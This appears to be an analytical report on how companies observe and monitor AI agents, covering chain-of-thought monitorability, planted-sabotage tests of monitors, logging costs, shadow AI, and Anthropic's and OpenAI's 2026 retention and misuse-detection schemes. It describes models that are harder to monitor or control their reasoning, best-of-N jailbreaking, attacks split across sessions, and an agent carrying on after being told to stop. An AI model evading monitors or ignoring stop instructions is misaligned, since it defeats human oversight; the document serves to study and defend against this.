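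Suppose Sol misbehaved 10 times in a given period and a monitor caught 80% of those cases, leaving 2 undetected. If Astra misbehaved 5 times in the same period and the monitor caught 60%, 2 would also go undetected. On these invented figures, Astra would be the better choice despite being harder to monitor, because the company would have fewer incidents overall. However, a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags for that reason, so the real fall in misbehaviour may be less than half. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

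Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. Large customers could ask vendors for it, and a deployer with an open-weight model and enough expertise could try it.

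Since vendors' scores aren't comparable, a company that wants to compare agents has to run its own test. It could copy the design of OpenAI's sabotage task by giving each candidate agent a copy of the ledger and telling it to reconcile the invoices and also make one improper change. The company would hide the second instruction from the monitor and count how many changes the monitor flags. It should also run the agents without the second instruction, to count false alarms. A small test won't separate similar models. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 planted changes, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%.

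The result also won't last. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, and six months later it released Astra, which is substantially better at controlling its chain of thought. A company that tested its monitor on one model should test it again before moving to another.

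## What does an organisation give up by choosing the more observable option?

A company that insists on good records may have to wait for features, buy a larger plan and protect a growing store of sensitive text about its own staff. If the approved agent is too inconvenient, employees may switch to one that leaves the company with no record.

### Features that arrive late or not at all

The clearest example of a missing capability is desktop control, in which an agent clicks and types in the programs on an employee's own screen. The finance team might need it if its accounting program has no connector. Anthropic released a preview on 23 March 2026 to subscribers on its personal plans, Pro and Max. According to a 9 November copy of Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Team and Enterprise plans still didn't have it. Another Anthropic guide from November describes a gradual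 rollout to those plans, but not for tasks started with the separate "Cowork" option. For more than seven months, an employee could get desktop control in Cowork on a $20-a-month personal plan, while the employer could not get it on a business plan.

Stricter settings remove more features. When an Enterprise customer applies Anthropic's HIPAA configuration to Cowork, it loses cloud sessions and the built-in browser and cannot turn them back on. A hospital's finance office could still reconcile invoices on a laptop, but it couldn't schedule the job to run overnight with the laptop closed.

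Where an agent runs also affects what it can do. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) tested OpenAI's agent for office tasks a few weeks after its July release. When the agent ran in OpenAI's cloud, Shlok could replay a timeline of what its browser had done. But Amazon's US site rejected the cloud browser, and Google Photos repeatedly timed out when the agent tried to copy an album. Both tasks worked when the agent ran on Shlok's own computer. Two failed tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a supplier's payment website could well reject traffic from a data centre too.

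A company can get around some of these limits by building its own agent. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's software carries out every click and takes every screenshot in an environment the company controls, so it can log each one. The company could run the agent on a separate machine with only the accounting program on it, but it would have to build and maintain the software, and the agent would lose access to whatever else is on the clerk's desktop. Anthropic doesn't offer the tool in Claude Managed Agents, which provides a transcript without the company having to build anything.

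### Is the gap a lag or a real conflict?

OpenAI sells desktop control to companies, which it couldn't sensibly do if they had no way to supervise it. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains how administrators can limit the feature to chosen applications, with rules that employees can't relax. For example, a company could allow the accounting program and block everything else. These controls restrict access but don't log activity, so they are better evidence that a company can limit desktop control than that it can later reconstruct each click.

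OpenAI's Enterprise customers seem to get some features after a delay. On 29 May, OpenAI released desktop control for Windows with the feature off by default for Enterprise users, whose companies had to ask for early access. By November, administrators could set the rules themselves. Cowork's transcripts, which took about six months to arrive, fit the same pattern. But some features reach businesses first. Anthropic launched Claude Tag and Claude Meetings, which adds Claude to video calls, on its business plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), OpenAI introduced shared, recurring "team tasks" for Enterprise customers in September.

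However, a lag can outlast the product. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* still warned that Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent, sent nothing to the Compliance API. OpenAI told customers to keep regulated, confidential and production data out of Atlas. The same month, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that Atlas would close on 9 August, less than a year after launch, and that its agent features would move into the ChatGPT desktop app. A company that had waited for Atlas's logs before using it would have gone without it for nearly the product's whole life.

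Vendors also have reasons unrelated to logging for holding a feature back. Anthropic warns that desktop control has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications, and strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Regulated Workspace* (2026) recommends that regulated customers limit the agent's connectors and websites and require a person to confirm important actions. This advice would make sense even if the logs were perfect. So a company that appears to give up features for observability is giving up some of them to avoid risks that an unlogged product would also carry.

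Most of the evidence from 2026 fits a temporary lag in observability better than a lasting conflict between observability and capability. If desktop control would save the finance team 20 hours a month, waiting seven months for it would forgo 140 hours of savings, while a permanent conflict would forgo 20 hours every month. One lasting trade-off is the monitorability tax, the extra computing or lost ability that can come with a model that is easier to monitor. Another is that a full record of desktop control includes pictures of the employee's screen. Better engineering can make that record available sooner but will also make it more intrusive.

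### What the records cost in money

Anthropic's Team plan costs $20 per seat a month, or $600 a month for a finance department of 30. A company that wants transcripts through the Compliance API needs the Enterprise plan instead. *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (2026), a personal website's guide to OpenAI's coding agent, lists audit logs only under OpenAI's Enterprise plan, which has a custom price. A small company would need a quote to find out what the logs cost, and the price would also cover features it may not want.

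Storing text is usually cheap. Suppose 200 employees each run five agent sessions a day, and each session produces a one-megabyte transcript. That comes to 250 gigabytes a year, counting 250 working days. Six years of transcripts would cost about $45 a month to store, assuming a price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month. If each session also produced 100 megabytes of screenshots, storing six years of them would add about $4,500 a month. Products that index logs and search them for threats often cost much more than plain storage.

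Staff time is likely to cost more than storage. In the earlier example of 10,000 ledger corrections, a fairly good monitor raised about 109 alerts, of which 100 were false. If a clerk needs five minutes to check each alert, finding the nine improper corrections takes about nine hours. The company may also have to pay for the monitor's computing, since providers charge for every word of the long transcripts a model reads.

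Live checks also need someone to keep a server running. The inference hooks that Anthropic sells require no software on employees' devices, but every prompt waits for the customer's server, so a slow server delays prompts across the whole company.

A company can save money by keeping every transcript but reading only those a simple rule picks out, such as any session that changes a supplier's bank account. It would then miss any problem the rule doesn't cover until somebody has another reason to look. The vendor may also pay for some of the checking. For example, OpenAI doesn't charge for its automatic reviews of browser actions when the employee signs in with a ChatGPT account. But the company still has to check payments against its own purchase orders.

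### The log as a target and a record of staff

A full log gathers prompts, files and passwords that would otherwise be scattered across many machines, so someone who breaks into it may learn more than from any one employee's laptop. Monitoring systems can be targets too. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read during the July incident included credentials for its security monitoring tool.

The same text may also end up in several places. In *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (May 2026), Anthropic announced 28 integrations that can pull conversations and uploaded files from the Compliance API. It later increased the number to more than 100. If a company connects three of these tools and each keeps the text of a conversation about salaries, the company has three more copies to protect.

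Agent logs record employees as well as agents. Anthropic offers customers data on each user's Cowork activity. Its newer "smart reports", in beta on the Enterprise plan, analyse what a team gets done with Claude and where its sessions run into difficulty. OpenAI added a by-user report to its usage exports in October. A manager could use this information to see who needs training, but also to judge people's performance by how they work with the agent.

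Employees may not realise how much their employer can read. OpenAI lets people on its Enterprise plan lock a chat with a four-digit PIN, which hides it from their ordinary history and search. The chat still appears in the logs the employer can retrieve through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. If a clerk locks a conversation about a medical problem, the employer may still be able to read it.

Each way of reducing these risks also removes something an investigator might need.

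The metadata that Cowork exports by default would be less useful than a full transcript to both a thief and an auditor, but it can still reveal sensitive information. According to Anthropic, the events always include employees' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect. A folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" could reveal planned job cuts. The events also always include error messages, which can repeat part of the request that caused them.

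A company can redact sensitive details at its collector, the program that receives the events, before storing them. But if it removes bank account numbers, it can no longer show that the agent redirected a payment. As a compromise, it can replace each number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The company can then check whether two entries contain the same account number without storing the number. This works only where the software recognises the number, and anyone who steals the key can test guessed account numbers against the codes.

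Deleting conversations sooner leaves less to steal, but it also destroys evidence and can make the product less useful. OpenAI lets owners of an Enterprise workspace set a retention period of 90 days or more, but warns that a shorter period limits how many past chats ChatGPT can refer to.

**Customer-held keys.** A company that controls the encryption keys can cut off access to stored data by withdrawing a key. *Codex Enterprise Compliance* also lists this option only under OpenAI's Enterprise plan. If the company loses the key, its evidence could become unreadable. The provider still has to process the prompt in readable form to answer it. Customer-held keys also do little for an employee who is worried about the employer, because the employer holds the key.

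Hosting the agent service gives the customer more control than holding the keys. According to Releasebot's *Claude Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Anthropic introduced a self-hosted version of Claude Managed Agents in private beta on 12 November. The customer controls the agent's credentials and session history but must also run and secure the service.

Running an agent on a laptop may protect privacy less than it seems to. *ChatGPT Work*, a staff guide from Chico State, a Californian university, says that conversations from desktop sessions remain on that computer. But OpenAI warns that it may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally. The university bars ChatGPT Work from its two most sensitive levels of data whether the work runs locally or in the cloud, which is the safer rule. A company that moves work onto laptops for privacy could lose its central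 record while the provider still holds some of the text.

### When employees use something else

All of these costs can push employees toward "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 find that this is common, but their results vary a great deal with the question and the people asked:

- Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed American adults in August 2025. MarketingProfs reports that 59% used AI tools for work that their employer hadn't approved. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, the figure was 93% among executives and senior managers.
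- Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* notes that all of them worked at organisations with at least 1,000 people. Between one-fifth and one-third used AI outside the control of the IT department, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.
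- PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, commissioned a survey of 1,250 office professionals. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, describes them as working at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Two-thirds admitted secretly using banned AI tools, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported.
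- Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, gives a figure of 27% for government professionals who report using tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned.

In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. That support may reassure the employee, but it doesn't give the company a log of that use. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 44% of employees have used AI in ways that break their employer's rules. This broader figure is a poor measure of displacement because it can include misuse of approved tools, such as uploading a forbidden file.

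The surveys offer only indirect evidence that limited tools drive people away. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States by BlackFog, a security vendor. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option. In the same survey, 60% were willing to accept security risks to work faster or meet a deadline. These answers concern attitudes, and an employee with a limited but approved tool may behave differently from one with no tool. The published results also don't separate agents from chatbots or show how many people left an approved tool because it kept a log. Several of the sponsors sell security or IT products, so they benefit from alarming results.

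The cost of displacement is also uncertain. WICPA's *Survey* (2025) cites an IBM figure that a data breach caused by shadow AI costs $670,000 more on average than one caused by approved AI. Companies with a lot of unapproved AI may have weaker security in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

A company can respond by blocking other AI services, but only on devices and networks it controls. OpenAI has a gentler method for Enterprise and Edu customers that have verified their email domain. When such a customer adds an employee who has to migrate from a personal ChatGPT workspace, the employee now has seven days to move or deactivate that workspace. The employee can export the old conversations first, so copies may leave the company's control. The method probably wouldn't cover an account under a private email address.

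The company can also make the approved tool more useful, even if it then records less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a finance team handles 1,000 invoices a month. If the approved agent is limited but keeps full transcripts, employees might use it for 600 invoices and personal AI accounts for the rest. If the agent is more capable but logs only metadata, they might use it for 950. The first agent gives investigators much better evidence about 600 invoices but none about the other 400, while the second gives them some evidence about nearly all of them. If the accounting system already records every change to an amount or bank account, the second agent may well be the better choice.

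A company can check whether restrictions are driving work elsewhere by comparing its network records from before and after it switches off a feature. If visits to other AI services rise as use of the approved agent falls, employees have probably moved some of their work. Phones and home computers won't appear in those records, so the true shift could be larger.

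## Should labs offer risky capabilities only where use can be observed?

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering its most capable models to customers who wanted it to keep no record of their use. The basic argument for letting the provider decide how much to record is that customers have little reason to consider harm to others. An employer decides how much to log mainly by weighing the consequences for itself, but if somebody uses the same model to break into a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients.

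### From mandatory retention to customer-held records

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners, and designated both as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the label applies to models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, go well beyond earlier generations and would be more dangerous if misused. Anthropic requires the prompts and outputs of these models to be kept for 30 days by default wherever the models are offered, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the text stays with the cloud company. Zero data retention isn't available by default in any workspace that can access a Covered Model. Anthropic extended the label to the 5.1 models on 31 August and the 5.2 models on 9 November.

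The rule changed nothing for most users, because consumer plans already kept conversations, as did chat and Cowork on the Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR) for the API, for Claude Code or through an outside cloud platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that it overrode ZDR terms customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. They could still use earlier Claude models under ZDR, so a finance team could keep its invoices out of Anthropic's storage by accepting a less capable agent.

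Many regulated customers refused Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports objections from banks, healthcare providers and law firms, and notes that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions. It also quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business if rivals didn't adopt the same one.

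OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's requirement to keep data logs. On 19 August, it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a way to look for misuse across many requests while still offering zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. In its post, OpenAI complained of "recent frontier-model deployments" that forced customers to let a provider keep sensitive content.

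On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored text into the customer's own cloud account. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. Work on EFS had started earlier, although the timing of the announcement suggests a reply to OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a security group for large American banks had spent months designing it with Anthropic.

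Willing's headline overstates the reversal. Thirty-day retention is still the default for every Covered Model. The temporary exception covers the Fable models but not Mythos, and it applies only to eligible customers' internal business applications. Anthropic does let certain products built on Claude offer the exception to their own business customers.

By early December, the two companies had released most of what they announced, but not all of it in finished form:

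- EFS entered public beta for eligible customers on 23 November, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. It works on Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow.
- The temporary ZDR arrangement is still running. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as its end date for Bedrock customers using Fable 5 and 5.1.
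- PSP is now an option in OpenAI's API documentation. Customers who combine it with ZDR must set up storage that they control and meet further technical requirements.

### Why checking one request at a time isn't enough

Both companies check each request as it arrives, even under ZDR, but some misuse gets past these checks.

Anthropic's example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that keeps no record of the requests it has checked can't detect that the 250th attempt resembles the previous 249.

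An attacker can also split the work across sessions, mapping a company's network in one, writing a login script in another and sorting through files in a third. Each could be an ordinary request from a systems administrator. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a campaign against roughly 50 organisations, taken from Anthropic's September threat report. In that campaign, an agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

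Stolen customer accounts are even harder to detect. If a thief uses a company's API key to write code, each request may look normal on its own. The provider can spot the theft only if it has a record of the company's usual activity to compare with the thief's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a case with no attacker, in which an agent carries on after someone has told it to stop. A monitor can recognise this only if it has access to the earlier instruction.

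A calculation with invented figures shows how much an account's history can help a provider identify attackers. Suppose that 1% of an honest customer's requests look suspicious, compared with 5% of an attacker's, and that each sends 200 requests. If the provider flagged every account with at least one suspicious request, it would flag about 87% of honest customers. If it flagged only accounts with seven or more suspicious requests, it would catch about 88% of attackers and flag about 0.4% of honest customers, assuming the requests are independent.

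But attackers are rare. With 100,000 honest customers and 10 attackers, the second rule would flag about 430 honest accounts and 9 attackers. Someone would have to read the text or know the customers well to tell them apart.

The provider could apply that rule by keeping only a count for each account and deleting the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system must retain some data to detect behaviour over time, but not necessarily the whole conversation. A count is much less intrusive, but it would leave reviewers with nothing to read, and a provider that learned of a new attack method today couldn't search last week's traffic for it. There is therefore a strong case for retaining some data, but whether to keep full conversations depends on how valuable those later searches and reviews turn out to be.

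### Who holds the text and who receives the flag

When a customer buys a Covered Model directly from Anthropic on standard terms, Anthropic stores the text of their conversations and scans it with automated systems. Employees can read a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after the system has flagged it. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations, and a log they can't alter records each time they open one. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. It can keep flagged text for up to two years.

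EFS works as follows when a customer turns on all of its options:

1. A request passes through the usual real-time checks and the model answers it.
2. The prompt and the answer go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's key. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for patterns across sessions and accounts. Its targets include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.
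4. If it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the alert from storage or through an API, and can feed it into its ordinary security software.
5. The security team reads the flagged transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company that wants all three has to choose each one. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data.

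PSP works in much the same way up to the alert. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's software examines related interactions together. In August OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. When the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

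| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who receives a flag | Whose staff can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered Model bought from Anthropic, standard terms | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, standard terms | AWS | AWS | AWS's |
| EFS with every option on | The customer | The customer | The customer's |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer's, unless it shares the text |

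The choice of cloud can therefore change who monitors the same model. AWS stores Bedrock traffic itself and doesn't share it with the models' developers. With EFS on Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company also runs the monitoring. Bedrock's terms for OpenAI's models are closer to Anthropic's than OpenAI's August post might suggest. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days, although eligible customers can ask for full ZDR.

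The customer's key stops the provider's employees from reading the text, but not its software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses that a program can't scan text without decrypting it. The customer has to trust that the program passes on only what the provider said it would, and neither company had published an independent audit when the article appeared. Gogia considers the approach entirely feasible and expects verification to be the hard part.

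OpenAI's Private Inference, which entered alpha testing with a small group of customers on 25 November, might help. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it processes prompts inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can check. If the monitoring software also ran in such hardware, a customer could confirm which program had read its text. Private Inference is still at an early stage, and OpenAI presents it and PSP as separate parts of one package.

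Both systems still allow people to observe use in some cases. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged for it and has people review them, even under ZDR.

### What if the customer is the wrongdoer?

Alerting the customer makes sense when the customer is a victim. Suppose an invoice agent starts probing the customer's payroll database at night. The customer's security team can find out within minutes whether somebody authorised a test, which Anthropic couldn't easily do. The same applies to a stolen API key or an employee using the customer's account for fraud.

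If the company's owners are behind the attack, EFS sends the alert to the suspects. They also hold the transcripts and write the report to Anthropic, so they could dismiss the alert as a false alarm. Anthropic still runs its real-time checks and can enforce its usage policy. But it didn't explain in its September announcement whether it learns of a Safety Case that the customer ignores, which may be the most important detail of the design for outsiders.

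PSP is stronger here because OpenAI gets its own signal whether or not the customer cooperates. Gogia said in August that under OpenAI's approach, the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. OpenAI could suspend a criminal's account based on that alert, but the alert is little more than a label. "Credential theft, high severity" could describe a gang or a security firm testing a client's systems with permission. The firm's contract might forbid it to share the text that would clear it, and the gang could send OpenAI an invented explanation.

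A dishonest customer might also delete the stored text or withdraw the key, leaving the monitoring software with nothing to read. A provider could reasonably refuse further requests until the storage works again, but neither the EFS announcement nor the PSP preview says what happens in this case.

Eligibility rules reduce the danger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that OpenAI's ZDR excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Someone who signs up with a credit card to plan an attack therefore doesn't get the private arrangement. The remaining risk comes from organisations that pass the eligibility check, and its size depends on how good the check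 is.

### Vetting the customer

A lab can also restrict a capability by deciding who may use it. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity work through Daybreak Trusted Access. Approved users get "reduced refusals", meaning the model turns down fewer requests about topics like malware and software vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's guide to the programme describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for vulnerability research and authorised attacks on one's own or a client's systems, and only organisations can apply. OpenAI relaxes refusals in its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users, who need separate approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

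OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, security skills and planned work, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. After approval, the relaxed behaviour stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. Customers may not resell it or build it into a product for outsiders.

Vetting has an advantage over monitoring because it can keep a dangerous user away before any harm occurs, without inspecting honest users' conversations. But it mostly assesses applicants as they are when they apply. An employee can turn dishonest later, and a thief who steals a vetted company's credentials gets access to a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI limits the risk from stolen credentials for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting API requests only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance.

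OpenAI doesn't rely on vetting alone for GPT-6 Cyber. Daybreak approval doesn't include ZDR, and customers must set up PSP before using ZDR in a GPT-6 Cyber project. OpenAI therefore makes observation a condition of using its most specialised cyber model, although it advertised against Anthropic's retention rule. Anthropic also combines vetting and observation for Mythos, which it offers only to approved partners and treats as a Covered Model.

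The companies differ more over where to draw the line. Anthropic requires retention by default even for Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Fable shares an underlying model with Mythos but already has another safeguard. According to Forrester's account of the June release, Fable 5 can block requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. Retention gives Fable a second defence against people who get past the block, so it should prevent less harm there than on a model with no block.

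### The case for restriction

The argument from severe harm can be written as a rough sum:

harm prevented per year = n × m × H

The expected harm that observation prevents each year is the number of attacks that get past the other safeguards, multiplied by the share that observation stops in time and the average harm from each attack. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two such attacks a year and a monitor stops only 5% of them. If each attack would cost $1 billion, observation prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. If each would cost $100,000, it prevents $10,000, which wouldn't justify recording anybody's work.

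When H is large enough, even a poor monitor can be worth having. This favours restricting a few dangerous capabilities and leaving ordinary ones alone. Anthropic's rule applies to every use of a model, so on Fable 5.2 it covers invoice reconciliation as much as attempts to write malware. That is easier to enforce than a rule about purposes, since attackers won't disclose theirs, but it burdens many harmless users. They can avoid the rule by choosing an older model, which will often be good enough for invoices.

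Observing an agent prevents harm only if someone acts on what they see in time. OpenAI's staff had alerts about their own agents two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face but let the test continue. An EFS alert that arrives on a Friday evening at a company with no weekend security staff may not prevent much either.

The argument for monitoring that customers accept most easily is that credentials can be stolen. Contracts and vetting apply to the customer, but neither restrains a thief. Monitoring for unusual use protects the customer's money and reputation as well as the thief's other victims. Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials, though it doesn't give a number.

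Observation also lets providers investigate harm after it happens. Chan and colleagues argue that when someone does harm with an agent, the authorities need a way to identify that user. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and the hospital notices within a week, a provider that keeps text for 30 days can look for the account responsible and warn other targets. If the hospital takes 45 days to notice, the provider will have deleted any text that its systems hadn't flagged.

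Moving the text to the customer's storage weakens this argument. The provider can't search text it doesn't hold, so an investigator has to get it from the customer, who may be the suspect. Gogia observes that ZDR shifts the work of gathering evidence elsewhere but doesn't eliminate it, and that PSP was never meant to be a forensic record. Labs that choose customer-held storage give up some ability to investigate in exchange for customers' trust.

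### Confidentiality

Some customers have duties they can't meet by relying on a provider's good intentions. Anthropic heard from companies that handle privileged legal documents, inside information about firms and drug safety reports, all of which are subject to rules about who may see them. Even without such rules, a company that lets another firm hold its data may have to tell all its customers and amend their contracts. One question for the banks that worked on EFS was "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

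EFS and PSP are a good reply to much of this because they show that a lab can require observation without keeping readable text itself. That makes compulsory storage by the provider hard to justify when a customer is able and willing to use them instead.

Privacy and legal problems remain. Willing advises buyers to ask whether the provider keeps metadata, telemetry and safety signals, and which countries' authorities can reach the infrastructure. Stored text can also become evidence in a lawsuit. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Under EFS or PSP a log does exist, and neither company has said whether someone suing the AI company could obtain it from a customer's storage.

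A company might also be subject to the retention rule without buying a Covered Model. Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch to Fable overnight. If the accounting service in the invoice example switched on standard terms, a provider would start keeping text from the company's invoices for 30 days. The company can guard against this by requiring vendors to tell it which models they use and how long anyone keeps its data.

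Small organisations are the hardest case. A two-partner law firm owes its clients the same confidentiality as a large one, but it may not be eligible for EFS or have anyone to run the storage. The version of PSP that OpenAI was developing would suit such a firm better, because the text would be stored on OpenAI's servers and the customer would hold the key. Until something like it is widely available, strict observation rules will favour large customers.

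### Power in the provider's hands

Chan and colleagues write that companies providing access to agents could hold "substantial power" as businesses and governments come to depend on them. A single company might supply agents for finance, law and other fields that separate regulators oversee, which creates conflicts of interest. The paper also raises the possibility that agents could quietly favour their developers, much as large online platforms have favoured their own products. It makes the case for visibility but does not recommend introducing its measures immediately, and it calls for more work on limiting the harms those measures could cause.

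A rule that riskier models run only under observation adds to this power. A provider that holds the text can learn what thousands of companies are working on, including companies it competes with. It also decides what counts as misuse and can cut a customer off. Forrester called Fable's safeguards a control that customers depend on but don't operate, and complained that Anthropic sets them without real public governance.

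Customer-held storage and a ban on human review considerably reduce the first power. Anthropic also says that it doesn't train on enterprise data without explicit permission. These measures barely reduce the second power. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had disclosed exactly what triggers a flag, and a customer that OpenAI suspends has to appeal to OpenAI itself. Having AWS or Google run the monitoring spreads the power a little, but only to other very large companies. AWS may suspend a customer that doesn't answer its emailed questions about suspected abuse.

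Labs can fairly keep some details secret, since a precise list of triggers would help attackers avoid them. That doesn't justify withholding the general categories, the number of accounts suspended or the share of appeals that succeed. Letting customers appeal to someone outside the company, who could see the evidence in confidence, would protect them more. A lab that makes monitoring compulsory should offer this, because its customers can't avoid being monitored without giving up the model.

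### Models that no provider observes

An attacker can avoid a provider's monitoring by running an open-weight model. If such a model can already do what the attacker wants, restricting a commercial model inconveniences honest customers and leads the attacker to use the open-weight one instead.

This objection is decisive for some capabilities and irrelevant for others, depending on how far the best restricted model is ahead of the best downloadable one. While the restricted model is ahead, restricting access keeps the stronger model from attackers and gives defenders time to use it. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview, which it gave to roughly 50 partner organisations in April and 150 by June, before it released Fable to the public. Once downloadable models catch up, restricting access protects almost nobody.

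Labs should therefore set conditions for lifting a restriction as well as for imposing one. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for adding a model to the Covered list and allows designations to change, but it gives no condition for removing a model. All six models designated since June are still on the list. A lab could review each restricted model every few months and lift the restriction when a downloadable model matches that model on the dangerous tasks that led to it.

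Ordinary competition between labs creates a similar problem. Anthropic foresaw that it could lose customers if it required data retention and others didn't, and within ten weeks OpenAI was advertising zero data retention (ZDR) to the same buyers. A single lab can keep a strict rule only if customers want its model badly enough or if rivals accept something comparable. The two companies have since arrived at similar designs without a public agreement, but either can still loosen its own.

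### No published detection rates

The weakest part of the case for restriction is the value of m, the share of attacks that observation stops. Neither Anthropic's EFS announcement nor OpenAI's PSP preview gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a count of cases that only cross-session monitoring found. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the June version of its policy, refers customers to a technical white paper on the threats that retention addresses and the privacy controls around it, but a description of those threats would not show how often monitoring catches them.

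The campaign against roughly 50 organisations is good evidence that attackers spread their work across sessions. But Pogorelec's account doesn't establish that stored text exposed this campaign. Anthropic might have found it through a victim's report or a real-time check.

Anthropic's conduct also casts some doubt on how necessary retention is for established customers. In June it would not sell them Fable without a 30-day record, but from September it let eligible ones use Fable with ZDR for nearly three months before the EFS beta opened. It probably reasoned that known companies doing internal work pose less risk than the general public, and it kept the right to withdraw this access. That is sensible, but it suggests that Anthropic thought the added risk for these customers was small enough to accept for commercial reasons.

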